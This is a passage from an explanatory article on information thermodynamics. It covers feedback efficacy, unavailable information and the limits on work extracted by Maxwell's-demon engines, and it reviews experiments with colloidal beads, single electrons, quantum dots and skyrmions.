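| 4 | 0.11 | 1.35 | 0.30 | −0.33 | 0.65 |
| very large | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

With a perfect sensor, the information limit is infinite and therefore useless, because specifying an exact position takes infinitely many digits. The limit from γ is finite, at 0.52 k_BT. For the noisier sensors in the table, the information limit is tighter.

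At N = S, γ is well above 1 but the ratchet no longer extracts work on average, so the average work alone is consistent with the ordinary second law. The feedback still raises Jarzynski's average, because some runs yield much more work than they would with a blind controller.

The last column gives a different ranking. A noisier sensor reports "beyond L" more often, so the controller moves the trap more often and the particle travels farther. If the aim is to move the particle to the right as fast as possible, the controller with γ = 1 is the best of these, although it is effectively tossing a coin and uses work to move the particle the extra distance.

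### Unavailable information

Sagawa and Ueda's equation with the information term can fail even when the sensor is perfect. Suppose the demon always knows which side the molecule is on but stops the partition when that side fills nine tenths of the box. Each time, it learns ln 2 nats and extracts k_BT ln 1.8 of work. The average in the equation is then 1.8/2 = 0.9, but the equation requires it to be 1.

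The missing 0.1 corresponds to reversed runs of the engine that have no forward counterpart. A reversed run starts with the molecule anywhere in the box, and inserting the partition at the nine-tenths mark traps it on the wrong side one time in ten. The forward counterparts of these runs would require a sensor error, and this sensor is never wrong. If it were wrong once in a million runs, the counterparts would exist, and each would contribute so much to the average that together they would supply the missing 0.1. Sagawa and Ueda recognized this problem and restricted the equation to sensors for which every combination of state and report is possible.

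Ashida and colleagues corrected the equation for perfect sensors. They define the unavailable information I_u as −ln of the probability that a reversed run gives the original report. The limit on the average gain becomes

⟨ΔF − W⟩ ≤ k_BT(⟨I⟩ − ⟨I_u⟩).

For the partition that stops at nine tenths, I_u is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 nats. The limit is 0.59 k_BT, which is exactly what the demon gains. When the demon removes the partition, the molecule spreads into the last tenth of the box without pushing anything, so the demon gets no work from knowing that the last tenth was empty.

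The correction makes a much larger difference for a particle in a spring-like trap. If the controller measures the particle's position exactly and moves the centre of the trap there, the average gain is ½ k_BT. The information and the unavailable information are both infinite, but their difference is exactly half a nat.

Potts and Samuelsson (2018), in *Detailed Fluctuation Relation for Arbitrary Measurement and Feedback Schemes*, show that the feedback efficacy γ is infinite for the same engine, even with an imperfect sensor. The engine yields only half a k_BT per measurement, but γ adds up how likely each position is to recur in its own reversed run. That likelihood is the same for every position, and there are infinitely many positions.

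Most real information engines have some unavailable information. As Goerlich and colleagues explain, experimenters usually hold the particle in a smooth trap instead of a box with hard walls, so in a reversed run there is always some chance of finding the particle on the wrong side.

Unavailable information and γ use the same return probabilities, the chances that reversed runs give their original reports. To get γ, you add the probabilities. To get I_u, you take their logarithms and average them according to how often each report occurs in the forward direction. Ashida and colleagues combine the two into a limit for a single measurement,

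⟨ΔF − W⟩ ≤ k_BT[ln γ − D(P‖R)],

where P is the distribution of reports and R consists of the return probabilities divided by γ. The relative entropy D is zero if each report occurs in proportion to its return probability. A Szilard engine with its partition a quarter of the way along has γ = 2, just like one with a central partition, since both reversed runs always return. But its reports have probabilities ¼ and ¾, so D is 0.13 and the limit is 0.56 k_BT, the same as the average work that Szilard's method gives for this engine.

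### Which limit is tightest

The gap between the corrected limit and the actual work depends on what the controller records. In the information ratchet with a perfect sensor and L equal to one thermal spread, a controller that records only whether the particle was beyond L gets 0.44 nats of information, of which 0.17 are unavailable. The corrected limit is therefore 0.26 k_BT after rounding, while the ratchet extracts 0.17 k_BT of work.

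Ruiz-Pino and Prados (2025), in *Entropic balance with feedback control*, prove that when the exact position is recorded, the corrected limit exactly equals the work for a broad class of engines. The sensor must be perfect, friction must dominate the motion, and no force may keep driving the particle around a loop. The result holds for any trap shape and any time between measurements.

Errors in the measurements change which limit is best. In *When trajectory-based bounds fail*, Ruiz-Pino, Bellon and Prados (2026) compared three limits using a vibrating springboard like Dago and Bellon's, with a thermal spread of about a nanometre. An electric force sets the springboard's resting position to the left or the right. At regular intervals, the controller measures which side the springboard is on and moves the resting position to that side. The position readings were almost perfect, so the researchers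 added random errors of a chosen size before the controller used them.

The simplest of the three limits counts all the new information each measurement supplies about the springboard's path. Another subtracts the unavailable information. The third, from Ruiz-Pino and Prados's earlier paper, uses only the current state and the latest report. It takes the mutual information between them just after a measurement and subtracts the information the previous report still carried about the state just before that measurement.

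Each measurement yields 0.17 k_BT of work when there are no errors, the resting positions are one thermal spread to either side of the middle, and the springboard has enough time to settle. The three limits on this work are 0.44, 0.26 and 0.36 k_BT, so subtracting the unavailable information gives the tightest limit. But this limit loosened fastest as Ruiz-Pino and colleagues increased the errors. The mutual-information limit became the tightest over a wide range, and it reached zero close to the point where the engine stopped producing work.

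The best limit for accurate measurements is the hardest to calculate. When measurements come in quick succession, each report depends on earlier ones, so the researchers had to estimate the probabilities of long sequences of reports. The number of possible sequences doubles with every extra report, and the data soon become too few for reliable estimates. Calculating the mutual-information limit doesn't require such sequences.

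### Efficacy as a unit of steering

Feedback efficacy, γ, meets some of the requirements for a unit of steering. It is a pure number, and its base-2 logarithm is in bits. Two independent procedures can measure it, and they should give the same answer. In the Szilard engine, log₂ γ is 1, which matches the one bit the demon learns.

The procedures work only for systems that can start in equilibrium and whose forces an experimenter can control, so they can't be applied to a company, which has no sequence of forces to reverse. Running the reversed protocols also becomes impractical if there are many measurements. In a simulation with two possible settings at each step, Sagawa and Ueda made 10,000 reversed runs for every possible sequence of settings. With fifty such steps, there would be about 10¹⁵ sequences.

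The baseline is γ = 1, the value for any open-loop controller (one that does not use feedback), however effective it is. In the same simulation, a particle sat on a ring with an uneven energy landscape. Switching between two landscapes at fixed times moved the particle to the right, but Jarzynski's average stayed at 1. Feedback moved it faster, with less work, and raised the average above 1. A heater on a timer would likewise have no efficacy by this measure, even if it kept the room at the right temperature.

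Comparisons between controllers are unreliable too. The maximum value of γ is the number of possible reports, so a controller with a three-way sensor can score higher than any with a two-way sensor. The two Szilard engines with different partitions have the same γ but yield different amounts of work. Potts and Samuelsson found a limit that is at least as tight as the one from γ and stays finite for continuous measurements. But they also showed that there are many ways to choose the reversed experiment, each with its own equation and information term.

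The most serious failure is that γ measures how well a controller saves work, whatever the controller's goal. The miswired controller of the two-state particle has γ = 0.2, because it swaps the energies whenever the particle is in the lower state. This always leaves the particle in the higher state, which is the right result if the goal is to store energy. At equilibrium the particle is in the higher state one time in ten, so for that goal the controller has an optimization power of 3.3 bits. The correctly wired controller has γ = 1.8, but it always leaves the particle in the lower state, where it would be nine times in ten at equilibrium. If the lower state is the goal, this controller has an optimization power of 0.15 bits.

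## Experiments with colloidal particles

Physicists have tested these limits, and γ itself, on colloidal particles, which in these experiments are plastic or glass beads in water, from a few hundred nanometres to a few micrometres across. The beads are large enough to see under a microscope, yet collisions with water molecules still jostle them with energies close to k_BT. A bead can therefore stand in for the molecule in Szilard's engine.

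### A particle on a spiral staircase

In *Information heat engine* (2010), Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues measured both the information a controller gathered about a colloidal particle and the energy gained by using that information. They compare the particle to one on a spiral staircase where each step takes about k_BT of energy to climb. Collisions sometimes knock it up a step but more often knock it down, so on average it descends. If someone puts a block behind the particle after each upward jump, it climbs, and in the ideal case placing the block takes no energy.

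The real particle was two polystyrene beads stuck together, each 287 nanometres in diameter. A linker molecule held the pair to the glass ceiling of a water-filled chamber at a single point, so it could turn but not drift away. Four electrodes on the floor of the chamber produced an electric field that changed direction a million times a second. A field that oscillates along one axis makes the pair line up with that axis, which gives two energy valleys per turn. A rotating field pushes the pair steadily round. Together, the two fields produced a tilted row of valleys, with barriers of about 3.05 k_BT and a slope of 1.13 k_BT per full turn.

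Each feedback cycle went as follows:

1. A camera photographed the pair, and a computer calculated its angle.
2. If the angle was in a chosen region near a peak, the computer turned the axis of the field after a short delay, so that peaks and valleys changed places. Otherwise it did nothing.
3. The next cycle began 44 milliseconds after the photograph.

The pair takes about 10 milliseconds to settle in a valley and about a second to jump out of one by chance. A 44-millisecond cycle was therefore long enough for the pair to settle but usually too short for it to escape. A swap turned the peak that the pair had reached into a valley, a quarter turn further up the slope than the previous one. With the shortest delay, 1.1 milliseconds, the pair climbed steadily in steps of 90 degrees.

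The camera found the pair in the chosen region in 5.9 per cent of cycles, so checking whether it was there yielded 0.22 nats of information, or about 0.32 bits. The free energy gained minus the work done on the pair averaged 0.062 k_BT per cycle, whereas the ordinary second law allows at most zero. Dividing 0.062 by 0.22 gives an efficiency of 28 per cent.

Because swaps were rare, the gain was about 1 k_BT per swap. Climbing a quarter turn stored only 0.28 k_BT of that. Most of the gain was work the pair did on the electric field when the swap lowered the pair's potential energy.

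An ideal Szilard engine has an efficiency of 100 per cent. Sagawa and Ueda (2012), in *Information Thermodynamics*, give two reasons why this one was less efficient. The swap was sudden instead of slow, and the controller did not use the information when the pair was outside the chosen region.

### Feedback that comes too late

Toyabe and colleagues also delayed the swap. When the swap is late, the pair has already slid off the peak into a valley. The swap turns that valley into a peak, which takes work, and the pair then tends to roll downhill. The pair climbed more slowly as the delay grew, and at long delays it went down the staircase.

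For each delay, the researchers measured γ both from the work and from reversed cycles. Each reversed cycle lasted 220 milliseconds so that the pair began in equilibrium. In some cycles they made the swap at the mirrored time and counted how often the pair ended in the chosen region. In others they made no swap and counted how often the pair ended outside that region. The sum of the two fractions agreed with the value of γ from the work over a broad range of delays.

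At long delays the average energy gain was zero or negative, so the ordinary second law held on average. But γ still differed from 1, because the late feedback still changed how the work varied from cycle to cycle.

As the delay grows further, γ approaches 1, its value without feedback, because the pair's angle at the swap no longer depends on its angle in the photograph.

### The camera and the computer

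The gain of 0.062 k_BT per cycle is about 2.6 × 10⁻²² joules at room temperature. If the camera and computer together used 100 watts, which is plausible but not a measured figure, they would use 4.4 joules per cycle, about 2 × 10²² times the gain.

The efficiency of 28 per cent includes none of this. Its denominator is k_BT times the information, about 9 × 10⁻²² joules, which is the minimum energy needed to measure and erase that information. Using a computer that draws half the power would therefore leave the 28 per cent unchanged. The figure is suitable for testing the second law, but it overstates the efficiency of the whole machine by 22 orders of magnitude.

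Toyabe and colleagues acknowledge that their demon is a macroscopic device that uses energy. They suggest that feedback could still supply energy to a nanomachine that nobody can drive directly.

### Lifting a weight

The staircase engine gained about 1.4 k_BT per second. John Bechhoefer's laboratory, which had tested Landauer's principle in a feedback trap, later built an engine designed for high power. *Maximizing power and velocity of an information engine* (Saha, Lucero and colleagues, 2020) describes this engine, in which a horizontal laser beam acts like a spring and holds a glass bead in water. Gravity pulls the bead slightly below the centre of the trap.

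The controller measures the bead's height every 20 microseconds. If the bead is a distance d above the centre of the trap, the controller raises the trap by 2d, so that the bead is now d below the centre. A spring stores the same energy whether something stretches or compresses it by d, so the move takes no work. But the bead now fluctuates around a higher point. If it is below the centre, the trap stays where it is. (In practice the bead moves a little before the trap does, so the researchers raised the trap by between 1.3d and 1.9d to keep the work at zero.)

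The energy that lifts the bead comes from the heat of the water. Du Buisson, Sivak and Bechhoefer (2024) point out in *Performance limits of information engines* that this engine cools the water, whereas dragging a bead upward in the ordinary way warms it.

Each measured value came from about 100 runs of 340 nanometres, with about 80 upward moves per run. The highest power was 1,066 k_BT per second, about 10,000 times that of an earlier engine that used similar laser power. The highest speed was 190 micrometres per second, about ten times as fast as the bacterium *E. coli* swims.

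When the controller measures almost continuously, the output depends on one number, δ. This is how far the bead hangs below the centre at rest, divided by its thermal spread. In units of k_BT per relaxation time (the time the bead takes to settle in the trap), the power is

P = δ √(2/π) e^(−δ²/2) / [1 + erf(δ/√2)].

It peaks at 0.295 when δ is about 0.845. A heavier bead gains more energy per move but rises above the centre less often.

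Measuring more often increases the power, but with diminishing returns. If the bead has time to settle between measurements, each one yields 0.19 k_BT on average for δ = 0.8. With 100 measurements per relaxation time, each yields about 0.003 k_BT, for a total of about 0.29 k_BT per relaxation time. Once measurement is this fast, the power is limited by the friction of the water and the stiffness of the trap. A stiffer trap needs a stronger laser, which eventually heats the sample too much.

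The engine also does not use downward fluctuations. Du Buisson and colleagues calculate that a controller able to collect the energy of every fluctuation would gain 1 k_BT per relaxation time by constantly moving the lowest point of the potential to the bead's position. The bead would then not rise on average, and all the energy would go into the trap, which cannot store it.

Sideways fluctuations are easier to use. In a trap that is equally stiff in all directions, moving the centre to any point at the same distance from the bead takes no work. *Harnessing higher-dimensional fluctuations in an information engine* uses the move that stores the most energy, which puts the centre directly above the bead, so sideways fluctuations also help lift the bead.

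Here too, the laser supplied far more power than the bead gained. At the settings that gave the best results, the laser delivered 0.4 watts to the trap, about 10¹⁷ times the 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts that the bead gained.

### Steering without storing energy

The same apparatus can also move a bead along a chosen path. *Trajectory control using an information engine* (2021) moves a bead 3 micrometres across horizontally, so that gravity plays no part. If the trap is pulling the bead towards the desired position, the controller leaves the trap where it is. If the trap is pulling the wrong way, the controller moves it to the mirror-image point on the other side of the bead, which reverses the force without doing any work. According to du Buisson and colleagues, the bead followed sine waves with a precision of about 10 nanometres and 1 millisecond. The bead can't follow a path that requires it to move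 faster than the engine's top speed, because the controller has to wait for fluctuations in the right direction.

Of all these experiments, this one is closest to steering in the everyday sense, but the thermodynamic measures do not detect the steering. In the ideal case, each move takes no work and leaves the free energy unchanged, so no energy is gained and γ is exactly 1, as it would be without feedback. But without feedback, the bead would stay near a fixed trap instead of following the path. Only the distance between the bead and the path shows that the controller is succeeding.

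### Making better use of a bad sensor

Saha, Lucero and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian information engine that optimally exploits noisy measurements*, returned to lifting a bead and dimmed the detection laser to make the measurements noisier. The bead was 4 micrometres across, and the controller took 41 readings per relaxation time. They compared two controllers with the same sensor and the same rule for raising the trap. One treated the latest reading as the bead's position, while the other estimated the position from all the readings so far.

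The first controller stopped working when the bead's thermal spread fell below about 0.7 times the spread of the sensor's errors. No upward move could then store energy without extra work from the trap. A single reading of a settled bead at this noise level still carries 0.2 nats of information, which the controller couldn't use.

This is because the bead is rarely far above the centre, while the sensor reads too high as often as too low. If the sensor is noisy enough, most readings above the centre are therefore false alarms. The bead also drifts back down in the 20 microseconds before the trap moves.

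The second controller corrects for both effects. At each step it does two things:

1. It predicts the bead's next position from its last estimate, using the known pull of the trap and of gravity.
2. It shifts the prediction towards the new reading by a fraction of the difference between the reading and its previous estimate. The noisier the sensor, the smaller the fraction.

This method, called a Kalman filter, gives the most accurate unbiased estimate possible here, and the controller needs to store only one running estimate instead of the whole history. The engine worked at every noise level. With accurate readings, both controllers reached about 0.27 k_BT per relaxation time, and with extremely noisy readings, neither gained much. The filter helped most at the noise level where the simple controller stopped working.

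So two controllers that receive identical readings can differ in useful output by anything from zero to the engine's whole output, depending on how they use the readings. The filter may also use more energy, since keeping a memory of past readings raises the minimum energy needed to run the controller. Saha and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

### An efficiency of 98.5 per cent

Paneru, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Lossless Brownian information engine*, built Sagawa and Ueda's information ratchet and used it to test the limit that subtracts unavailable information. Their plastic bead was 1.99 micrometres across and had a thermal spread of 28 nanometres in its trap. A detector located it to within 1 nanometre. If the bead was more than 14 nanometres to the right of the trap's centre, the controller moved the trap 28 nanometres to the right within 20 microseconds. The bead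 hardly moved during those 20 microseconds, because it takes about 3 milliseconds to settle.

The engine extracted an average of 0.197 k_BT of work per cycle over 100,000 cycles. The available information was 0.200 nats, which gives an efficiency of 98.5 per cent. The two ways of measuring γ gave 1.378 and 1.390, close to the theoretical value of 1.383.

This looks like a huge improvement on the 28 per cent of the staircase engine, but the two figures have different denominators. Toyabe and colleagues counted only whether the pair was in the chosen region. The same work from Paneru and colleagues' engine can be compared with three amounts of information:

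| Information counted | Amount (nats) | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position to the nearest nanometre | 4.75 | 4% |
| Whether the bead is beyond the threshold | 0.62 | 32% |
| Position, minus the unavailable part | 0.200 | 98.5% |

The later engine is only slightly more efficient than the earlier one if its efficiency is calculated as it was in 2010. The efficiency in the first row also depends on the detector, because a more precise detector would lower it without changing the work.

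A controller can have a poor strategy and still reach an efficiency near 100 per cent. If the threshold were two thermal spreads from the centre instead of half a spread, the engine would extract only 0.034 k_BT per cycle and would still count as lossless. The experiment confirms that a real device can reach the limit, but the amount of work extracted there depends on the threshold and is greatest at about 0.6 thermal spreads.

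### Waiting for a rare event

An engine can gain more per cycle if it waits for a large fluctuation. Archambault, Crauste-Thibierge and colleagues (2024), in *Information engine fueled by first-passage times*, used this approach with a vibrating springboard instead of a bead. The controller checked the springboard's position every half microsecond and switched the force the first time it passed a threshold.

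When measurements are this frequent, successive readings are almost the same, which makes the information hard to calculate. Archambault and colleagues counted the controller's possible actions instead of the possible readings. A run of 1,000 yes-or-no readings has about 10³⁰¹ possible sequences, but the controller can switch at only 1,000 times. For a threshold 0.3 thermal spreads from the middle and resting positions 0.9 spreads to either side of the middle, their formulas give 0.64 k_BT of work per switch and a limit of 0.69 k_BT. Their measurements agreed with the theory. Moving the threshold and resting positions outward increased the work per switch but also lengthened the wait for each switch, and power was greatest when both distances were about one thermal spread.

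*Piston-Like Information Engine I* (2025) applies the same idea to many particles. Lasers form a flat box around a group of colloidal particles. When a strip next to one wall happens to be empty, the controller moves the wall across it. This compresses the particles without doing work on them, and the experiment then extracts mechanical work as they push back.

If the particles don't interact, moving the wall across an empty strip raises their free energy by k_BT ln(1/q), where q is the probability that the strip is empty, as the conversion from bits to joules requires. With 100 particles, a strip covering 1 per cent of the box is empty 37 per cent of the time, and moving the wall across it adds 1.0 k_BT. A strip covering 5 per cent is empty 0.6 per cent of the time and adds 5.1 k_BT.

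Relative to equilibrium, the larger compression scores 7.4 bits of optimization power and the smaller one 1.45 bits. But the controller would have to look about 170 times, on average, before it could move the wall across the larger strip, so a high score here mainly reflects a long wait. The controller gains 0.37 k_BT per look with the small strip and 0.03 k_BT with the large one.

### What a measurement is worth

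These engines have become faster and come close to their theoretical limits, but few do anything useful with the energy they extract. Goerlich and colleagues note that in most of them that energy turns back into heat or stays stored in the particle's position. The exceptions they name are much larger machines, such as one in which small vibrating robots push a partition that lifts a weight. They also note that most published efficiencies assume that erasing the record takes only Landauer's minimum energy, which practical engines rarely reach.

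In *Optimal Control of a Mesoscopic Information Engine*, Panizon (2026) calculates how to move a trapped particle to a target by a deadline with as little total energy as possible when every measurement uses energy. Even an exact measurement yields at most ½ k_BT of work, so a measurement that uses more than that is never worthwhile. If measurements use less, the best controller waits between them, so that the particle drifts far enough for the next measurement to recover the energy it uses. At 0.25 k_BT per measurement, the controller should measure about every 0.84 relaxation times, for a net gain of 0.19 k_BT per relaxation time if the trap doesn't have to travel to a new position. If measurements used no energy, the gain would be 1 k_BT per relaxation time.

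Moving the particle also takes energy because of friction. At a speed of one thermal spread per relaxation time, friction uses up all the energy that could be gained from measurements, even if the measurements themselves took none.

Because of the deadline, a measurement with the same number of bits is also worth less energy late in the task than early on. To benefit from a measurement, the controller moves the trap towards the particle, but it must then bring the trap to the target in the time left. With two relaxation times to go, an exact measurement is worth at most ¼ k_BT. If each measurement uses 0.3 k_BT, the best controller stops measuring three relaxation times before the end.

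Real sensors use far more energy than these amounts. The standard detection laser in the gravity-lifting engine had a rated power of 20 milliwatts, so it could emit about 4 × 10⁻⁷ joules, or about 10¹⁴ k_BT, between readings.

Making the bead fluctuate more than the measuring device can improve the balance. Du Buisson and colleagues report an experiment that applied a random electric force to the bead. The bead then behaved as if the water were much hotter, while the minimum energy for processing information still depended on the temperature of the apparatus. The output rose by orders of magnitude and could exceed that minimum. The electric force supplies the extra energy, so this doesn't break the second law. Wind turbines and self-winding watches also run on fluctuations much larger than thermal ones.

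### From positions to joules

As in the feedback-trap test of Landauer's principle, the researchers in these experiments calculated work from trajectories. In the staircase experiment, a camera recorded the pair's angle. To find the energy landscape, Toyabe and colleagues repeatedly swapped the peaks and valleys on a fixed timetable. They divided the circle into 3-degree segments and counted the moves between segments in about a million video frames. If a move from one segment to another is twice as likely as the reverse, the second segment is lower in energy by k_BT ln 2. The work done in a swap is the difference in energy between the two landscapes at the pair's angle.

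Paneru and colleagues found the stiffness of their trap in a similar way, from the spread of the undisturbed bead's positions. At 300 K, a spread of 28 nanometres implies a stiffness of 5.3 piconewtons per micrometre, from which the potential energy at every position can be calculated. So the experiments record trajectories and the frequencies of outcomes, and the energies in joules are calculated from these using the known relation between probability and energy at equilibrium.

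The same relation gives the baseline for the bead, though no such formula exists for the room that the robot tidies. An experimenter can also measure the baseline by leaving the bead alone and counting where it goes. Because the bead settles in milliseconds, 100,000 fresh starts take less than two hours, which is enough to measure a probability of about one in 100,000, or 17 bits. For rarer outcomes, the experimenter can calculate the probability from the shape of the trap. For example, the chance of finding the bead more than eight thermal spreads to the right is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 50 bits, which is probably too rare ever to observe.

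## Experiments with single electrons

A sharper detector supplies more digits of a bead's position, so how much information a controller has about the bead depends on what you count. An electron that can only be on one of two pieces of metal avoids this problem, because finding out which piece it is on provides at most one bit. Researchers can therefore compare the work they extract directly with k_BT ln 2.

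### The single-electron box

A single-electron box consists of two metal islands a few micrometres long, separated by an insulating layer so thin that electrons can tunnel through it. Each island contains at least a hundred million conduction electrons, but the state of the box depends only on which island holds one extra electron. Moving a second electron across would take far more energy than k_BT, so in practice the box has two states. The other electrons act as the heat bath.

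The voltage on a nearby electrode, the gate, sets the energies of the two states. If n is the number of extra electrons on the right-hand island, the energy is

E_n = E_C(n − n_g)²,

where n_g is proportional to the gate voltage and E_C is about 13 k_BT at 0.1 K. At n_g = ½ the two states have the same energy, and the extra electron is equally likely to be on either island. Raising n_g favours the right-hand island, and lowering it favours the left. A transistor next to the box detects where the electron is, because its current changes when the electron moves.

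Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*, ran such a box as an engine at 0.102 K. Each cycle had four steps:

1. The gate stays at the midpoint while the electron hops between the islands about once a second.
2. The transistor detects which island the electron is on.
3. About 15 milliseconds later, the gate voltage changes quickly, so that this island is 3.4 k_BT lower in energy than the other. This traps the electron.
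4. The gate returns to the midpoint over 10 seconds, and the electron gradually starts to hop again.

Apart from a term that cancels over the cycle, step 3 lowers the occupied island by 1.7 k_BT and raises the empty one by the same amount, so the gate gains 1.7 k_BT of work. Step 4 would use up all of that work if the electron stayed where it was. But heat sometimes lifts the electron to the higher island, whose energy is falling at the time, so a very slow return takes only 1.04 k_BT and leaves a net gain of 0.66 k_BT. A much larger energy difference would bring the gain up to k_BT ln 2, or 0.69 k_BT.

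Over 2,944 cycles, the engine extracted an average of 0.75 k_BT ln 2, or about 7 × 10⁻²⁵ joules. In the cycles where the gate moved the right way, the average was about 0.9 k_BT ln 2. When the gate moves the wrong way, it raises the energy of the occupied island, which takes an extra 3.4 k_BT. The gap between the two averages implies that this happened in about 3 per cent of cycles. The electron has a 2 per cent chance of changing islands during the 15-millisecond delay, so most of these errors probably came from acting late rather than misreading the position. Koski and colleagues calculated that a controller that guessed, and so was wrong half the time, would have to supply 1.55 k_BT ln 2 per cycle.

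The gate traps the electron on whichever island it already occupies, which is the left one in half of the cycles and the right one in the other half. The engine doesn't steer the electron to a chosen island. At the end of the cycle the electron is free again, and the lasting result is the extracted work.

### Varying the error rate

Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental study of mutual information in a Maxwell Demon*, tested the equality that Sagawa and Ueda derived for feedback with measurement errors. They used a similar box at 0.1 K and needed to control the detector's error rate, so they changed how strongly a computer smoothed the transistor's signal. With less smoothing, more noise got through and the controller misread the electron's position more often. The researchers found the true position by smoothing the same signal heavily, then counted the cycles in which the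 controller's reading was wrong. The error rate ε ranged from 0.02 to 0.13.

Since both islands are equally likely, a correct reading carries ln 2(1−ε) nats of information and a wrong one carries ln 2ε. The average is

⟨I⟩ = ln 2 + ε ln ε + (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε).

At ε = 0.1 the average is 0.37 nats, the same as for the unreliable sensor in the Szilard engine. Over the range of the experiment, it falls from 0.60 nats at ε = 0.02 to 0.31 nats at ε = 0.13.

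For each of five error rates, Koski and colleagues recorded between 925 and 1,734 cycles and averaged e^(−W/k_BT − I), where W is the work done on the box. The equality requires this average to be 1. The measured averages matched this value within the measurement uncertainty, which Pekola and Khaymovich's review *Thermodynamics in Single-Electron Circuits and Superconducting Qubits* (2019) gives as 8 per cent. Toyabe and colleagues had tested only the form with γ, so this was the first test of the form that contains the information itself.

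The work fell faster than the information as errors became more common. At the lowest error rates it was close to 0.7 k_BT ln 2. At ε = 0.13, the researchers' formula gives almost exactly zero, even for an infinitely slow return, although each reading still carries 0.31 nats. Their controller always made the energy difference between the islands 4.3 k_BT, which is too much for such an unreliable detector, because each wrong move then uses up the gains from several right ones. With a difference of 1.7 k_BT, the same readings could yield up to 0.26 k_BT of work per cycle. (The remaining 0.05 nats are out of date by the time the gate moves.)

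The feedback efficacy γ barely reflects this failure. By the same formulas, it falls only from 1.86 to 1.66 over the range of error rates, even though the engine extracts no work at the end of that range.

### A controller on the same chip

In both experiments the controller was a computer outside the refrigerator, and nobody measured the heat it produced. The researchers also calculated the work and heat in the box from the electron's hops instead of measuring them directly. Pekola and Khaymovich note that this is usual for systems this small. Koski, Kutvonen and colleagues dealt with both problems in *On-chip Maxwell's demon as an information-powered refrigerator* (2015) by building the controller into the circuit and measuring temperatures.

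The controlled system was a transistor with one small island, through which a voltage of 20 microvolts drove electrons one at a time. The controller, or demon, was a single-electron box next to it. One cycle goes as follows:

1. An electron enters the transistor's island.
2. An electron leaves the demon's island in response. The positive charge this leaves behind attracts the first electron, so the first electron needs energy to get out.
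3. Heat from the transistor's metal supplies that energy, and the electron leaves.
4. An electron returns to the demon's island. Its negative charge repels the next electron, which therefore needs energy to get in.

Electrons in the transistor thus keep climbing in energy and taking heat from the metal around them. The demon has to respond before each electron moves on, so the researchers gave its junctions a much lower resistance than the transistor's.

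The metal on both sides of the transistor cooled while the demon warmed. When the researchers set a gate so that the demon couldn't respond, they could cool either side but never both, and the transistor as a whole produced heat. With the demon working, the transistor lost heat at about 6 attowatts (6 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts) and the demon produced heat at about 19 attowatts. The voltage source supplied about 12 attowatts, which accounts for the difference to within rounding.

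Koski and colleagues estimated that information flowed at about 25 million nats per second, for about 4 million electrons crossing the transistor. They got this rate by dividing the demon's heat by k_BT, and justified the method with a calculation in which the heat and the information agreed to within 15 per cent at low voltages. This experiment therefore measured energy more directly than the 2014 experiments did, but it measured information less directly, because nobody compared the states of the demon and the transistor for each electron.

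At these temperatures, 25 million nats per second would permit at least 21 attowatts of cooling, so the transistor achieved less than a third of the limit. One reason is that the demon responded successfully to only about 52 per cent of the electrons. The account includes the demon's own heat but not the refrigerator that kept the chip's surroundings at 40 millikelvin.

### Producing a current

Chida, Desai and colleagues (2017), in *Power generator driven by Maxwell's demon*, built an engine that delivers electrical power at room temperature. It is a silicon box holding about 100 electrons, with a transistor on each side as a door. The controller starts with the left door open and counts the electrons in the box every 60 milliseconds. When the count has risen by two, the controller closes the left door and opens the right one, and when the count has fallen by two, it switches back. This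 switching turns the electrons' random motion in and out of the box into a current from left to right.

Opening and closing the doors can also push electrons directly, which would produce a current without using any information. To rule this out, the researchers opened and closed the doors on a fixed schedule and adjusted another electrode until the current was zero. With feedback, about one electron then crossed every eight seconds. This is steering in the ordinary sense, because there is a preferred direction and a measured baseline of no net movement.

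The electrons kept crossing against an applied voltage, so the engine delivered power, at most about 5 × 10⁻²² watts. That is 0.12 k_BT per second, roughly 9,000 times less than the power of the engine that lifts a bead with a laser. The energy gained was about 18 per cent of k_BT times the information. Chida and colleagues assumed that the electron counts were never wrong. Errors would reduce the information and leave the energy unchanged, so 18 per cent is a lower limit.

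### Newer engines

Quantum dots, which are small enough to have separate energy levels for single electrons, have made the comparison of work and information more exact. In *Information Thermodynamics in a Quantum Dot Szilard Engine*, Barker, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) used a dot in a nanowire. The dot's occupied and empty states play the same part as the two islands. Their detector was wrong 2 per cent of the time, and they could raise this error rate by replacing some readings with random ones.

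Barker and colleagues compared two limits on the work: the mutual information, and a limit from the theory of Potts and Samuelsson that depends on how often each report recurs in reversed runs. They carried out the reversed runs much as Toyabe and colleagues did to find γ.

For energy shifts of 0.75 k_BT and an infinitely slow return, the theory gives these values per cycle, in k_BT:

| Error rate | Work extracted | Limit from mutual information | Limit from reversed reports |
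| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.291 | 0.595 | 0.296 |
| 0.3 | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.134 |
| 0.5 | −0.069 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.444 | 0.693 | −0.444 |

The measurements agreed closely with the theory once Barker and colleagues allowed for the finite speed of the return. Either limit can be the tighter one, and they differ most in the last row. A detector that is always wrong still supplies a full bit, but this controller acts as if the reports were correct and loses 0.444 k_BT every time. The limit from reversed reports predicts this loss exactly because it accounts for how the controller responds to each report.

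An engine can also lose work by running too fast. Aggarwal, Rolandi and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid optimal work extraction from a quantum-dot information engine*, calculated the best way to bring a germanium dot's energy back to its starting value in a given time, then tested the results at 0.18 K over a hundredfold range of speeds. Slow cycles extracted nearly k_BT ln 2 each but delivered almost no power. Running the engine fast increased the power but left little work per cycle. The best schedule for the fastest cycles is almost entirely a sudden jump at the start and another at the end. It extracted about 1.8 times as much work as a steady ramp, though the work varied more from cycle to cycle than in slow operation.

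Miki, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *An information circuit driven by a skyrmion Maxwell's demon*, measured the flow of information itself at room temperature. Their device contains two skyrmions, particle-like magnetic patterns one to two micrometres across that drift randomly in a thin film. Each can be at the top or bottom of its own strip, and they repel each other. A microscope tracks one skyrmion, and a current pushes the other to the opposite end. When random motion brings the first skyrmion level with the second, the current pushes the second away again. The pair therefore cycles through its four arrangements, mostly in one direction.

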